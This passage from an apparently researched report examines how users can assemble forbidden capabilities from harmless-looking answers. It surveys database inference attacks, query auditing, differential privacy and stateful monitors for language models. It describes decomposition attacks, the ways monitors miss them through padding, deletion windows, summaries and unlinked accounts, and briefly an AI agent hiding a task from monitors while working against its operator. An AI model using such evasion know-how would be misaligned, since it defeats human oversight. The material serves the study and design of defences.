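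The example comes from *The Tracker* (1979), by Denning, Denning and Schwartz, and uses an invented college of 12 people. The database also refuses questions about more than ten people, because a user could otherwise work out one person's figure by subtracting the total for everyone else from the total for the whole college. Both limits check each request separately, and neither prevents the subtraction in the example.

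In this example, the group of four women is a "tracker" for the professor. Finding a new tracker for each person would take some work, but Denning and colleagues also described a "general tracker", a single group that exposes anyone in the database. If *n* is the number of records and *k* is the size of the smallest permitted group, any group with between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members will do. For the college, this means four to eight people, so the seven men qualify. The user can then find the professor's salary in three steps:

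1. Add the men's total ($104,000) to the women's ($90,000), which gives $194,000 for the whole college.
2. Ask for the total of everyone who is either a man or a female computer science professor, which is $119,000, and add the women's total again. This gives $209,000.
3. Subtract $194,000 from $209,000, which leaves $15,000, because the sum in step 2 included the professor twice and everyone else once.

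None of these questions covers fewer than five people. Denning and colleagues proved that a general tracker always exists if the database has at least 4*k* records and they fall into at least 2*k* + 1 distinguishable classes. Most useful databases easily meet this condition. In one medical database, ten characteristics were enough to tell 98% of the records apart. A user could also find a tracker by guessing, since under simple assumptions more than 99% of possible groups often qualify. Raising the minimum group size would make the database useless for statistics before it made the records safe. The researchers concluded that a database can't both keep individual records completely secret and give exact totals for any group a user chooses.

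### Auditing each question against the earlier ones

In query auditing, a program called the auditor sits between the user and the database and records every question and answer. Before releasing a new answer, it checks whether that answer, combined with the earlier ones, would reveal a protected value, and refuses if it would. In the college example, the auditor would give the total for the five women and then refuse the total for the four. A user who asked about the four first would get that total but not the total for the five, so what a user can learn depends on the order of the questions.

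In the lecture slides *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov distinguishes this online form from offline auditing, which checks a finished set of questions and answers for a disclosure that has already happened. An offline audit can't prevent the disclosure, but an investigator can use it to identify which user to talk to.

For totals, the auditor can treat each answer as an equation and check whether the equations determine any of the unknown values. It also has to know what the user knows about those values. Shmatikov gives an example with four secret numbers and three answers:

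- *x* + *y* + *w* = 1
- *y* + *z* = 1
- *x* + *z* = 1

If the numbers can take any value, many combinations fit the three answers, so the answers are safe. But if each number must be 0 or 1, perhaps because it records whether someone has a disease, the same answers reveal all four numbers, because the only combination that fits is *x* = 0, *y* = 0, *z* = 1 and *w* = 1.

Auditing can also require a lot of computation. Motwani, Nabar and Thomas (2007) compared two definitions of what it means for a batch of queries to reveal forbidden information. They found a reasonably fast method for checking one, but showed that the other, which seemed more desirable, was NP-hard to check. No known method for an NP-hard problem is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Online auditing also has to be quick, because the user is waiting for a reply. According to *An Efficient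 Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure*, existing methods needed excessive time and memory to stop users from narrowing a value down to a small range.

A service that runs a language model can easily keep a ledger like the auditor's by storing each user's questions and answers, but interpreting it is harder. A database total has an exact meaning, so the auditor can work out what it has disclosed. A paragraph about a port may include a mistake or a detail that nobody asked for, and the service has no equations to solve to determine what it has disclosed. If the service had another model check every group of three answers in a supply officer's history of 200, that model would have to read 1,313,400 groups. A practical monitor would have to choose which combinations to examine and could miss the important one.

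Database auditors also start with a definite list of secrets. In *Auditing SQL Queries*, Motwani, Nabar and Thomas (2008) assume a "forbidden view", a specified part of the database that should have stayed confidential. An organisation can write a similar list for a convoy's route, day and hour, but its list for weapon software would be less complete.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

An auditor can disclose a secret by refusing to answer. Suppose a database holds three secret numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and will report the largest number in a group. A user asks for the largest of all three and learns that it is 9. The user then asks for the larger of *a* and *b*. The auditor looks up the true answer, which can lead to two results:

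- If the larger of *a* and *b* is 9, the user still can't tell which of them it is, and *c* could be anything up to 9. The auditor answers.
- If the larger of *a* and *b* is less than 9, then *c* must be 9. The auditor refuses.

A user who knows how the auditor works can therefore infer from a refusal that *c* is 9, the value the auditor was meant to hide.

Shmatikov passes on a more damaging example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. The user learns that three numbers add up to 15 and then asks for the largest. Their average is 5, so the largest must be at least 5. If it is more than 5, the auditor answers, because the user still can't work out any particular number. The auditor refuses only if all three numbers are 5, so the user can work out all of them from the refusal.

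Refusing even the first question can leak information. In another of Nissim's examples, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone learn a number to within 1. If it refuses to give the sum of the first two numbers, both must be near 0 or both near 100, since only then would the sum reveal them that precisely. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third numbers and gets 50. This rules out a second number near 100, so the first two are near 0 and the third is near 50. The auditor had checked the new answer against its earlier answers, but not against its earlier refusal.

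*Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013) describes the remedy, simulatable auditing, in which the auditor decides whether to answer a question without looking at the true answer. The auditor uses only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the user already has. The user could run the same calculation and predict the decision, so a refusal reveals nothing about the data.

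However, the auditor has to withhold some harmless answers. After reporting that the largest of *a*, *b* and *c* is 9, it always refuses to give the larger of *a* and *b*, because an answer below 9 would reveal that *c* is 9. If each number is equally likely to be the largest and there are no ties, the leaky auditor would refuse only a third of the time. Similarly, after reporting a sum of 15, an auditor that tolerates no disclosure must always refuse to give the largest number, because an answer of 5 would reveal that all three numbers are 5, even though this may be very unlikely. An organisation could accept a small chance of disclosure and answer anyway.

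A monitor for a language model can leak information in the same way. In the convoy example, the first two answers used 4.39 of the 5 bits allowed, which left 0.61 for the answer about the gate. If the monitor calculates the total from the true answer, it will allow the answer when the gate lets heavy vehicles out for 16 or more hours a day and refuse when the gate does so for 15 or fewer. The user can therefore infer from a refusal that the gate has restricted hours. A monitor that doesn't leak would count the bits for the most revealing possible answer, a single hour, and would refuse the question even if the gate were open day and night.

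The remedy also works well for monitors that use a list of completion sets. Such a monitor needs only the kind of piece the user wants and the pieces the user already has, so it can allow or refuse a request before the model writes anything. If the organisation keeps the list secret, refusals may still show the user that a certain combination matters. A check that reads the model's draft reply can't fully adopt the remedy, because the draft contains the true answer. But it can catch sensitive details that the user didn't ask for, so an organisation may reasonably accept some leakage.

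### The Chinese Wall

An auditor has to work out what a set of answers reveals. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), Brewer and Nash avoid this calculation by deciding in advance which items conflict. They modelled the rule for consultants that Fong later used as an example. Financial firms had a strong reason to follow the rule because the UK Stock Exchange's requirements on the matter had the force of law.

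The model groups all files about one company into a dataset, and groups the datasets of competing companies into a "conflict of interest class". A user may open a file if it belongs to a dataset the user has already opened, or to a class in which the user has opened nothing. The system records which files each user has opened in a table with a row for each user and a column for each file.

Suppose the system holds files on one bank and two oil companies. A new analyst can open any of them, but opening one oil company's files closes off the other's. The bank's files remain available. Ordinary clearances can't express this rule, because they specify what a person may see without recording what that person has already seen. If a manager wants one analyst to cover for a sick colleague, the manager can check the table to see whether a conflict exists, which the analyst's clearance wouldn't show.

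This freedom of choice can leave a firm short of staff. The firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest class, and sometimes more. Brewer and Nash describe a firm with five analysts, each with access to a different car manufacturer. If all five have also opened the files of Oil Company A, nobody can work on Oil Company B. A headquarters that applied the rule to an assistant could have the same problem on a small night shift.

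In the earlier example with pieces A to D, the completion sets were {A, B, C}, {A, D} and {B, D}. Since A and B each conflict with D, the wall has to put all three in one class and C in a class of its own. A user can then obtain only one of A, B and D, so nobody can complete the product. However, the wall also stops a user from having both A and B, which are harmless together and were the two most requested pieces. A monitor that used the completion sets directly would allow that pair. The wall is simpler to run, but it suits conflicts between two items better than combinations that become harmful only with a third piece.

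The classes are also harder to define for a language model's answers. A file about an oil company clearly belongs with that company's other files, but a weather forecast could help someone plan an attack on the port, a convoy schedule or a family outing.

Brewer and Nash attach the record to the human user, because otherwise someone could open two competing datasets by using a different program for each. A service that starts a new record with every session leaves the same loophole.

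The record also has to cover what users write. Suppose one analyst may read the files of Oil Company A and the bank, and another may read those of Oil Company B and the bank. If the first copies a note about Oil Company A into the bank's files, the second can read it there. To prevent this, the Chinese Wall model lets users write to a dataset only if they can't read another company's confidential files. Brewer and Nash exempt files that disguise the company's identity well enough, but they assume that this is possible and leave the problem of inference aside. In *On the Chinese Wall Model*, Kessler (1992) considered the write rule very restrictive and proposed adding new walls as information moves. A staff that pastes a language model's answers into shared briefings would need one of these two solutions, and the write rule would stop much of the sharing that briefings are for.

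The system counts only what a user has opened on that computer. It therefore misses anything an analyst learns in conversation, and two users can defeat it by pooling their answers.

### A budget for answers

Some databases protect records by adding random errors, or noise, to their answers. A fixed amount of noise fails if users can ask enough questions, because the errors tend to cancel out. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) tested this on a simulated database of 100 records that gave counts with normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 4. An attack recovered the protected values with a mean accuracy above 95% after 1,150 questions and above 99% after 2,050.

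Differential privacy deals with this by limiting the total that all the answers can disclose. Take two databases, *D* and *D*′, that differ in one person's record. A method *M* of producing noisy answers is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible answers *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) is in *S*].

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. If it is small, the answer is almost equally likely whichever record the database holds, so it reveals little about that person. Losses add up. If a user receives *m* answers with losses ε₁ to εₘ, the total loss is at most

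ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₘ.

An organisation sets a budget for the total and stops answering when the budget runs out. Suppose the budget is 1 and each answer uses 0.1, so the user can have ten answers. An observer starts out thinking it equally likely that a certain employee does or doesn't have an illness. After one answer, the observer can be at most 52.5% sure that the employee has it, and after all ten at most 73.1%. These limits hold even if the observer knows everyone else's records. Query auditing can't guarantee such limits, because an outside fact that the auditor didn't account for may complete the disclosure.

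The protection makes the answers less accurate. A common method for counts adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, which gives the following choices for a budget of 1:

| Loss per answer | Number of answers | Average error in each count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 people |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 people |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 people |

An average error of 100 people hardly matters in a census but makes a count of depot staff useless. More refined accounting allows somewhat more answers within the same budget, but giving more answers still means making each one less accurate.

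Developers can apply differential privacy to a model's answers as well as to its training. In *Auditing Private Prediction*, Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues used simulated attackers to test four such methods. Differential privacy sets an upper limit on how much a method can leak, and a successful attack establishes a lower limit.

This guarantee covers individual records, but a convoy's schedule may affect hundreds of entries in fuel, staffing and gate records. Differential privacy is designed to let users learn patterns that many records share. Adding noise also doesn't suit the supply assistant's work. A driver can't rely on a road report that is deliberately wrong some of the time, and random changes to a program would probably break it.

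The running budget is more useful than the noise. If the organisation decides in advance how much of the budget each kind of question uses, the decision to refuse depends only on how much the user has already used, so it reveals nothing about the answer. But these amounts would be estimates for a language model. In differential privacy, the privacy loss follows mathematically from the amount of noise, whereas nobody can prove that a paragraph about a quay supplies 0.1 of a target package. Without that proof, a budget can slow a user down and flag a long history for review, but it can't guarantee that the user hasn't already completed the package.

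The organisation must also decide whether each user gets a separate budget or all users share one. Separate budgets let users collect more by working together, while a few busy supply officers could use up a shared budget.

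## Monitors that read a language model's history

Researchers usually have a second language model judge the user's history, instead of using equations as a database auditor does. The second model can detect a dangerous combination of answers that nobody listed in advance, but it can also miss one or flag ordinary work.

### The working parts

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by three design choices: which part of the record it receives, how often it gives a verdict, and how it scores suspicion. The operator also chooses the score at which the monitor raises a flag. Lowering this threshold catches more harmful histories but also flags more harmless ones.

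Suppose the headquarters adds a monitor to its supply assistant. When an officer asks about the opening hours of a depot gate, the service could take these steps:

1. Find the officer's earlier questions and answers in the stored record.
2. Select or summarise the ones that seem relevant, because reading months of work at every request would be slow and expensive.
3. Give the judge this selection and the new question, and ask whether they could form part of a forbidden product.
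4. Refuse the request, or send the history to a human reviewer, if the score reaches the threshold.
5. Otherwise answer, and add the question and answer to the record.

A mistake at any step can make the result wrong. For example, if the second step drops the answer about roadworks, even a perfect judge can't connect it with the gate.

*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes several monitors that read a whole conversation but reduce it to a single score. It also cites an analysis showing that averaging the risk of each turn isn't enough. In the convoy example, if each of the three answers scores 1 out of 10, the average is also 1, which doesn't show that all three concern the same convoy.

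The timing of the check matters too. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), a study of image stories that are hateful only as a sequence, recommends judging all the user's requests together before generating each new image. Only a provider that keeps the full session can do this. *THRD* (2026) describes a design that checks each reply after the user has received it, and the result affects only the next turn. The delay does little harm if the user still needs several pieces of the capability, but the check comes too late if the reply contained the last one.

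### One conversation

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, introduced a monitor that judges the conversation so far each time a new request arrives. It also introduced DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 tasks for testing monitors. The tasks include questions, image requests and jobs for AI agents, which are models that use software tools. Each task has a version divided into parts that look harmless.

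The divided tasks succeeded against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 87% of the time on average. A small monitor with a carefully written prompt had a defence success rate of 93%. It outperformed Llama Guard 4 and o3-mini and cut costs by 90% and delay by 50%. The paper's abstract describes the defence as "surprisingly easy" but doesn't report how often the monitor blocks harmless requests.

Pramod and colleagues later tested 17 monitor configurations on the agent tasks from DecomposedHarm and a second set of attacks. Each monitor read one conversation at a time. For DecomposedHarm, they used 582 harmful and 583 harmless conversations and let each monitor flag at most 10% of the harmless ones, which would be the false-block rate if every flag stopped the conversation. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, generated the agent's side of the conversations and served as the monitor in the results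 below.

They also measured whether a monitor's first flag was well timed, meaning that it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the completion of the overall goal. In one conversation, this window ran from message 25 to message 68.

| What the monitor received and judged | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 78.4% | 33.4% |
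| The whole conversation, judging the tasks together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Relevant quotations that a separate step had extracted | 93.2% | 49.5% |

(Each column uses the threshold that gave the best result, so the two figures in a row may come from different settings.)

A monitor that received only the agent's latest message still caught more than three-quarters of the harmful conversations. This may be partly because the agent writes each message after reading everything before it, so the latest message can reveal what the earlier requests were for. Some individual steps were also plainly harmful, such as sending an email to steal passwords. The four answers about the port contain no such step, so they would probably be harder to catch.

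Almost all the poorly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early flags, and for one of them the conversation so far contained nothing harmful. A service that blocked at the first flag would often refuse pieces that its scope boundary permits. Choosing the threshold on separate data, as a real operator would have to, lowered the share of well-timed flags by a further 12 percentage points on average.

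It is also debatable when harm begins. Two models labelled the same 40 conversations and chose exactly the same message as the start of harm in 67.5% of them.

### One account over many sessions

In Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that follows one account across sessions. They cite a man who detonated a device outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but had not asked directly how to build a bomb.

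The benchmark covers biology and computer security, not military planning. The researchers generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept those that safety-trained models refused, weak models got wrong, and several strong, more permissive models answered the same way. That left only 50 biology questions and some on computer security. An attacker using GPT-5 got 1.3% of the biology questions right by asking them directly and 50.6% by dividing them into parts. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing accounts for some of the correct answers.

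The monitor first scores each of a user's requests separately. It then passes up to 30 of the most suspicious to a judge model, which classifies the user as harmful or not. The researchers simulated users with between 10 and 400 earlier requests. They measured performance by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With a smaller safety model the researchers had trained on similar attacks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

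Brown and colleagues report performance across many thresholds, with no single false-block rate. If the scores of harmful and harmless users followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUC of 0.86 that flagged 1% of harmless users would catch about 21% of harmful ones. This estimate is rough because the real scores may be distributed differently, but a monitor with a seemingly high AUC can still miss most harmful users when the operator tolerates few false alarms.

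### Separate sessions and many accounts

*FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 24 real cyber campaigns from published incident reports. Investigators had directly observed the attackers using a language model in 13 of them, and the evidence was weaker or missing for the other 11. The researchers split each campaign across separate sessions with no shared context. For comparison, they generated harmless work of similar length, such as system administration and course preparation.

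One monitor combines a user's sessions into a graph. Each point is an action the model took with a software tool, and lines connect actions that belong to the same session or mention the same file, web address or machine. A classifier scores how suspicious each action is, and each connected group gets the score of its most suspicious action. The seven classifiers tested achieved F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.96, while a check on single prompts did little better than chance.

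Mehta and colleagues report accuracy, which can be used to estimate a false-block rate. In the test on the rarest campaign, almost all the actions were harmless and the best classifier was 94.7% accurate, so it must have wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless actions. The weakest classifiers wrongly flagged about 16%. These rates are per action. If the errors were independent, a 5% rate would give a harmless user who performs 20 actions a 64% chance of at least one false flag.

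The harmless data may also have made detection easier. In an early version, each harmless session was unrelated to the others, which made the two groups very easy to tell apart. The researchers corrected this and matched several other features, but acknowledge that differences may remain. Cyber campaigns also suit this kind of graph because their parts often involve the same files and machines, whereas the answers about roads, ships, equipment and weather might share only the name of the port.

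A monitor can also compare different users. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built one that groups similar requests from many accounts. It works in four stages:

1. An ordinary monitor scores the new request together with its current session.
2. Another program turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and uses it to find related material from other sessions and accounts.
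3. The system stores the most suspicious examples in each group and removes duplicates.
4. If the new request is suspicious enough, or the group has accumulated enough moderately suspicious examples, a judge compares them and decides whether to allow the request.

The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, runs so rarely that about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay. The researchers hid simulated attacks, based on computer-security exercises, in harmless traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it, so an attacker who was caught may already have received some useful answers.

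With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75.0%, with wrong refusals in 2.72% of harmless conversations. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 65.8% and the ordinary monitor 55%, both with a wrong refusal rate of 1.47%. History still helped, but less reliably as harmful requests became rarer. Grouping requests by content doesn't show who will combine the answers. This is the central difficulty for monitors without reliable user identities, including TwinGate.

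### How many alerts are real

A harder test of false alarms uses harmless requests for the same pieces that an attack needs. Sun and colleagues gave a judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, small sets of programming requests and asked whether each set was enough to complete a forbidden task. The judge had an AUC of 0.758. To catch every set that completed a task, it would have had to flag 48.3% of the sets that didn't. Poor storage or selection can't explain this failure, because the judge was given the relevant requests.

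The researchers also adapted the DecomposedHarm monitor to search earlier traffic for related requests. On types of task they had not used to develop or tune it, only 2.54% of attacks succeeded, but the monitor refused 64.73% of legitimate requests for the same functions. The DecomposedHarm result therefore doesn't apply to a service where many users legitimately need those functions.

Even a much better monitor would produce mostly false alerts if real aggregation is rare. Suppose a public service checks 100,000 user histories a day, and 10 of them belong to people who are assembling a forbidden product. The monitor detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These invented figures give

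true alerts = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alerts = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000.

Only 9 of about 1,009 alerts, or 0.9%, are real. If each alert takes 15 minutes to review, the service needs about 32 people working eight-hour days to find nine of the ten users the monitor is meant to catch.

| Change to the example | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
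| The monitor detects every real case | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| False alarms fall to 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| False alarms fall to 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 100 users are aggregating, not 10 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |

Perfect detection would hardly change the share of alerts that are correct, because the false alerts come from the 99,990 harmless histories. Lowering the false-alert rate helps much more. At the 10% limit on that rate that Pramod and colleagues used, this service would have about 10,000 false alerts a day.

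The FragBench results show the same effect. The best classifier was about 95% accurate on every campaign. Its F1 was 0.956 over all campaigns but only 0.063 on the rarest one. Unless the classifier missed nearly all of the rarest campaign, this means that only about 3% of the actions it flagged were part of that campaign.

Benchmarks often make harmful users much more common than they would be in practice. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), a paper on copying a model through its answers, acknowledges this about its own tests, in which 50 colluding accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts, depending on the test. On a real service with 100,000 accounts, they would make up 0.05%. In the invented example, the share is 0.01%.

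With so few true alerts, it would be hard to justify banning users automatically. A second check that kept 90% of the true alerts and dismissed 99% of the false ones would leave about 8 true and 10 false alerts, provided the two checks made unrelated mistakes. A second model reading the same text would probably repeat many of the first model's errors, while a reviewer who could ask the officer's supervisor about the work would have new evidence.

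A smaller organisation, such as a headquarters with 200 users, would have about two false alerts a day at the same 1% rate, few enough for a security officer to investigate. But if the errors were independent from day to day, a harmless user would have a 92% chance of at least one false alert in 250 working days. In practice, the same people would probably get repeated alerts because their jobs are unusual.

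### Diluted, interrupted and summarised histories

The pieces of a forbidden product may be scattered among hundreds of ordinary requests. A user could add the ordinary requests as padding, but an authorised officer's normal work also produces them. A monitor that keeps only the latest requests will lose the older pieces as new ones arrive. This was one reason Brown and colleagues kept the most suspicious requests in their 2025 benchmark. Their method was less affected by unrelated requests, but heavy padding still greatly increased the false-positive rate of every classifier they tested.

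Selecting requests by suspicion also assumes that the important ones look at least slightly suspicious. Suppose a supply officer has made 400 requests, four of which are the questions about the port, and the monitor keeps 30. If those four look no more suspicious than the rest, the chance that the monitor keeps all of them is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (400 × 399 × 398 × 397), or about 1 in 38,000.

The judge would almost certainly be missing one of the pieces. Even when related requests leave some sign of their purpose, a longer conversation may not make it clearer. In the 2026 study by Brown and colleagues, the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. As a single conversation grew, the rate rose at first and then leveled off.

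A monitor can also miss the connection between requests made far apart. Suppose a service deletes records after 30 days and a user asks the four questions on days 0, 20, 40 and 60. The monitor never has more than two of them at once. Some monitors keep older evidence but give it less weight, as THRD does according to *Cognitive Firewall*. If the weight halved every week, evidence from four weeks ago would count for one-sixteenth as much as new evidence. Reducing the weight makes sense for anger or persuasion that builds up in a conversation, but a user who saved a useful answer a month ago can still use all of it.

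A monitor that keeps everything can raise false alarms because of old suspicions. When six people spent two months testing the 2026 monitor, ambiguous examples stayed in its memory too long and raised the false-positive rate. In response, the researchers removed duplicates and showed the judge only the most suspicious examples. To detect aggregation, the operator might do better to store the record of which pieces a user has received separately from guesses about the user's intentions, and to keep that record longer.

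Summaries take up less space than full histories, but they may omit the detail that matters. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) reproduces instructions for a model that summarises groups of conversations. The model must describe each group in two sentences and give it a name of at most ten words that reflects most of the statements, not just one or two. Such a summary might accurately describe an officer's 200 requests as routine transport planning, but it would probably leave out the one answer that gave the opening hour of the gate.

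Extracting exact quotations can preserve such details. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, this method caught nearly as many harmful conversations as when the judge read the whole text, and its flags were the best timed. They also cite earlier research in which monitors often did better with less information. But the extraction step has to recognise which details are relevant. The opening hour may seem unimportant until the user learns which day the convoy will travel, and by then the service can recover the hour only if it kept the original text.

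Having a monitor keep a running list of suspicions may also work better than only giving it more history. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a software project. Monitors that only received more history missed the task, but one that tracked suspicious signs as they accumulated caught it. The agent was working against its operator, so the setting differs from that of a human user collecting permitted answers.

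Even a complete history shows only what the service gave the user. Without provenance records, which trace the parts of a document back to their sources, a reviewer can't tell whether the user combined the answers or used each for a separate job.

### What it costs to keep a history

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism and treat its false alarms as an ethical problem. In their tests, when the agent refused at the first harmful step, most of the monitors that judged its actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations. In a real service, reviewers might read private conversations that had already ended without harm. In the base-rate example, they would open about 1,000 harmless histories every day.

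Storing less text doesn't necessarily protect users. A short list of someone's 30 most suspicious requests may contain the most sensitive things they asked, and make them look worse than they did in context. Operators also shouldn't assume that summarising a history makes it anonymous. *CLIOPATRA* is a study of extracting private information from one kind of summary.

An armed force's log of questions and answers may be more sensitive than any single answer in it. If a supply staff asked about the roads, shipping and weather at one port in the same week, the log may reveal a coming operation even though every answer came from public sources. Officials might have grounds to classify the log as a compilation. The storage system, the judge and the human reviewers would then all need approval for that level of secrecy, although the assistant handled only unclassified questions.

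The monitor also gathers related requests in one place, from different sessions and sometimes from different people, so someone who gained access to it could learn more than any one user could. If a commercial supplier runs the monitor, the supplier may be able to piece together the operation that the headquarters wanted to protect. If the headquarters forbids the supplier to keep records, the supplier can't compare requests from different sessions, and the headquarters has to run the monitor itself.

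An organisation can sometimes keep much less data. In the earlier example with pieces A to D, a monitor with the list of completion sets needs only four yes-or-no entries per user, showing which pieces the user has received, and not the text of the requests. This record works only for combinations on the list, and anyone who obtained the list would learn which pieces matter. If the service has also deleted the text, a reviewer can't check whether an answer recorded as piece C actually contained it, and an officer who is wrongly flagged has no record to support an appeal.

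## When requests cannot be linked to one another

A record of the pieces each user has received is useful only if the service can tell which requests come from that user. On a public service, one person may hold several accounts, and several people may share one. Sun and colleagues distinguish a group of requests that the service can link, perhaps because they come from the same account, from the party that receives the answers and can combine them. If each linked group matched one party, a stateful monitor could stop that party from completing the capability. They asked how well any monitor could do when an attacker uses identities that the service can't connect.

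### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose a public assistant receives the four questions about the port from four accounts in one afternoon. A haulier might be asking about the roads, a shipping clerk about the schedule, an engineering student about the equipment and a sailor about the weather. Or one planner might own all four accounts and copy the answers into a notebook. Everything the service can observe, including the wording, accounts and times, is the same in both cases.

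A rule that uses only this record makes the same decisions in both worlds, because it has the same information at every step, assuming that any random numbers it draws are also the same. If it allows all four answers, the planner gets the completion set in the second world, while nobody in the first has more than one piece. If it refuses the weather forecast, it stops the planner in the second world but turns away a sailor in the first. Even if it refused everything, the operator wouldn't know whether there had been a planner.

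Further analysis of the same record doesn't help. Sun and colleagues prove that the result also covers anything the service calculates from the requests, including summaries, classifier scores and the model's own draft replies. A second model that checks the drafts would read the same drafts in both worlds. It could remove a sensitive detail, which might make the answer less useful to the planner, but the sailor would lose that detail too.

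The two worlds needn't be equally likely. Four strangers rarely ask about the same minor port in one afternoon, so a monitor can reasonably treat the coincidence as evidence that the requests are related. The argument proves that a monitor can't always tell from the record who combines the answers. Estimating how much protection a service can achieve also requires an assumption about how much such coincidences reveal.

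### What protection costs

The main theorem assumes that, among all the requests for a given piece of the capability, each is equally likely to be the attacker's. Sun and colleagues' other assumptions favor the service. It has the complete history of requests and unlimited computing power, and it knows exactly which requests it can link and what each one provides, so a service with less information can't do better.

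An attacker might need two answers from a language model to complete a forbidden task. Besides the attacker, 20 legitimate users ask for the first answer and 50 ask for the second. Withholding either answer would stop the attacker, so the service chooses the first, which fewer legitimate users want. It can't tell which of the 21 requests is the attacker's, so it would have to refuse all of them to be certain of stopping the task. If the service will refuse only 5 legitimate requests on average, the best it can do is refuse all 21 requests a quarter of the time, and the attacker succeeds the other three-quarters of the time.

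The general result is

lowest achievable attack success = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

*B* is the expected number of legitimate requests that the service refuses, and *D* is the number it would have to refuse for full protection. In the example, *B* is 5 and *D* is 20, so the formula gives 75%. When there are several tasks, *D* is the total number of legitimate requests for each task's least requested piece, and the formula gives the attacker's chance of completing the least protected task. Under the best possible defence, the attacker's chance of completing at least one task is the same.

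The result depends on these assumptions:

- The attacker fixes a plan in advance and makes one attempt at each piece.
- The listed pieces are the only way to make the product.
- No request counts towards more than one task or more than one piece.
- Nothing the service can observe makes one request for a piece more likely to be the attacker's than another.
- The service knows which piece of each task has the fewest legitimate requests, and makes a single random choice that applies to every task.

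The last assumption favours the service. The third works slightly against the service, because refusing a piece that several tasks share protects all of them. When the researchers merged functions so that tasks shared 80% of them, the burden of full protection fell by about a quarter. The fourth assumption matters most, and it will fail whenever the attacker behaves differently from everyone else.

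In the researchers' benchmark there are 11,393 legitimate requests, and *D* is 1,998. Full protection would therefore mean refusing 17.54% of them. (The 17.12% given earlier for a blocking set comes from a smaller part of the same benchmark.) If the service may refuse only 1%, *B* is about 114, and the formula gives

1 − 114/1,998 = 0.943.

Even an ideal service would let the attacker succeed at least 94.3% of the time. Each further percentage point of refusals lowers this by the same amount:

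| Legitimate requests refused | Lowest achievable attack success |
|---|---|
| 1% | 94.3% |
| 5% | 71.5% |
| 10% | 43.0% |
| 17.54% | 0% |

A service could stop some tasks while refusing fewer legitimate requests if it started with the tasks whose pieces few people want. Stopping a quarter of the tasks this way would mean refusing 2.23% of legitimate requests, but the attacker could still complete the other three-quarters.

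### When newcomers stand out

Legitimate users often follow a pattern. A port's regular customers, for example, may check its weather every morning from the same accounts. If an account that has never asked for the forecast requests it, the service has some reason to treat that request differently, even though its wording is identical to the regular customers' requests.

Sun and colleagues studied a rule that selects one necessary piece from each task and refuses it to groups the service doesn't yet recognise. Suppose the service switches the rule on at random in a share λ (lambda) of cases, and that *d* is the false-block rate when the rule is always on. Then

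false-block rate = λ × *d*, and attack success = 1 − λ.

The results depend on *d*. In the most favourable arrangement, all the legitimate requests for a function came from one stable group, and the attacker's request came from a new group. The rule stopped every attack and refused 91 of the 11,393 legitimate requests (about 0.80%), or one for each task. The rule also refuses a legitimate group while it is new, but this matters little if the group goes on to make many requests.

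In the least favourable arrangement, each legitimate user's work came from a fresh group, as the attacker's did. The same protection then had a false-block rate of 17.54%, the figure from the theorem. The requests had the same wording in both arrangements, and only the groups differed. With the false-block rate capped at 1%, a service could leave the rule on all the time in the first arrangement but only about 6% of the time in the second.

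The researchers also drew random groupings between these extremes. At a 1% false-block rate, median attack success was 80.24%, and the middle 90% of groupings ranged from 35.96% to 90.85%. They don't claim that any of these groupings resembles a real service, and no public data shows how legitimate users are grouped. A supply assistant with a stable staff may be fairly close to the favourable end, while a public service that gains thousands of new users a day is probably much further from it.

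Even in the favourable case, the refusals fall mainly on new users, such as an officer in the first week of a posting, who may need the answers more than anyone. The rule also gives little protection against an authorised insider, because the service already recognises that person as a regular user.

### Ten policies on matched requests

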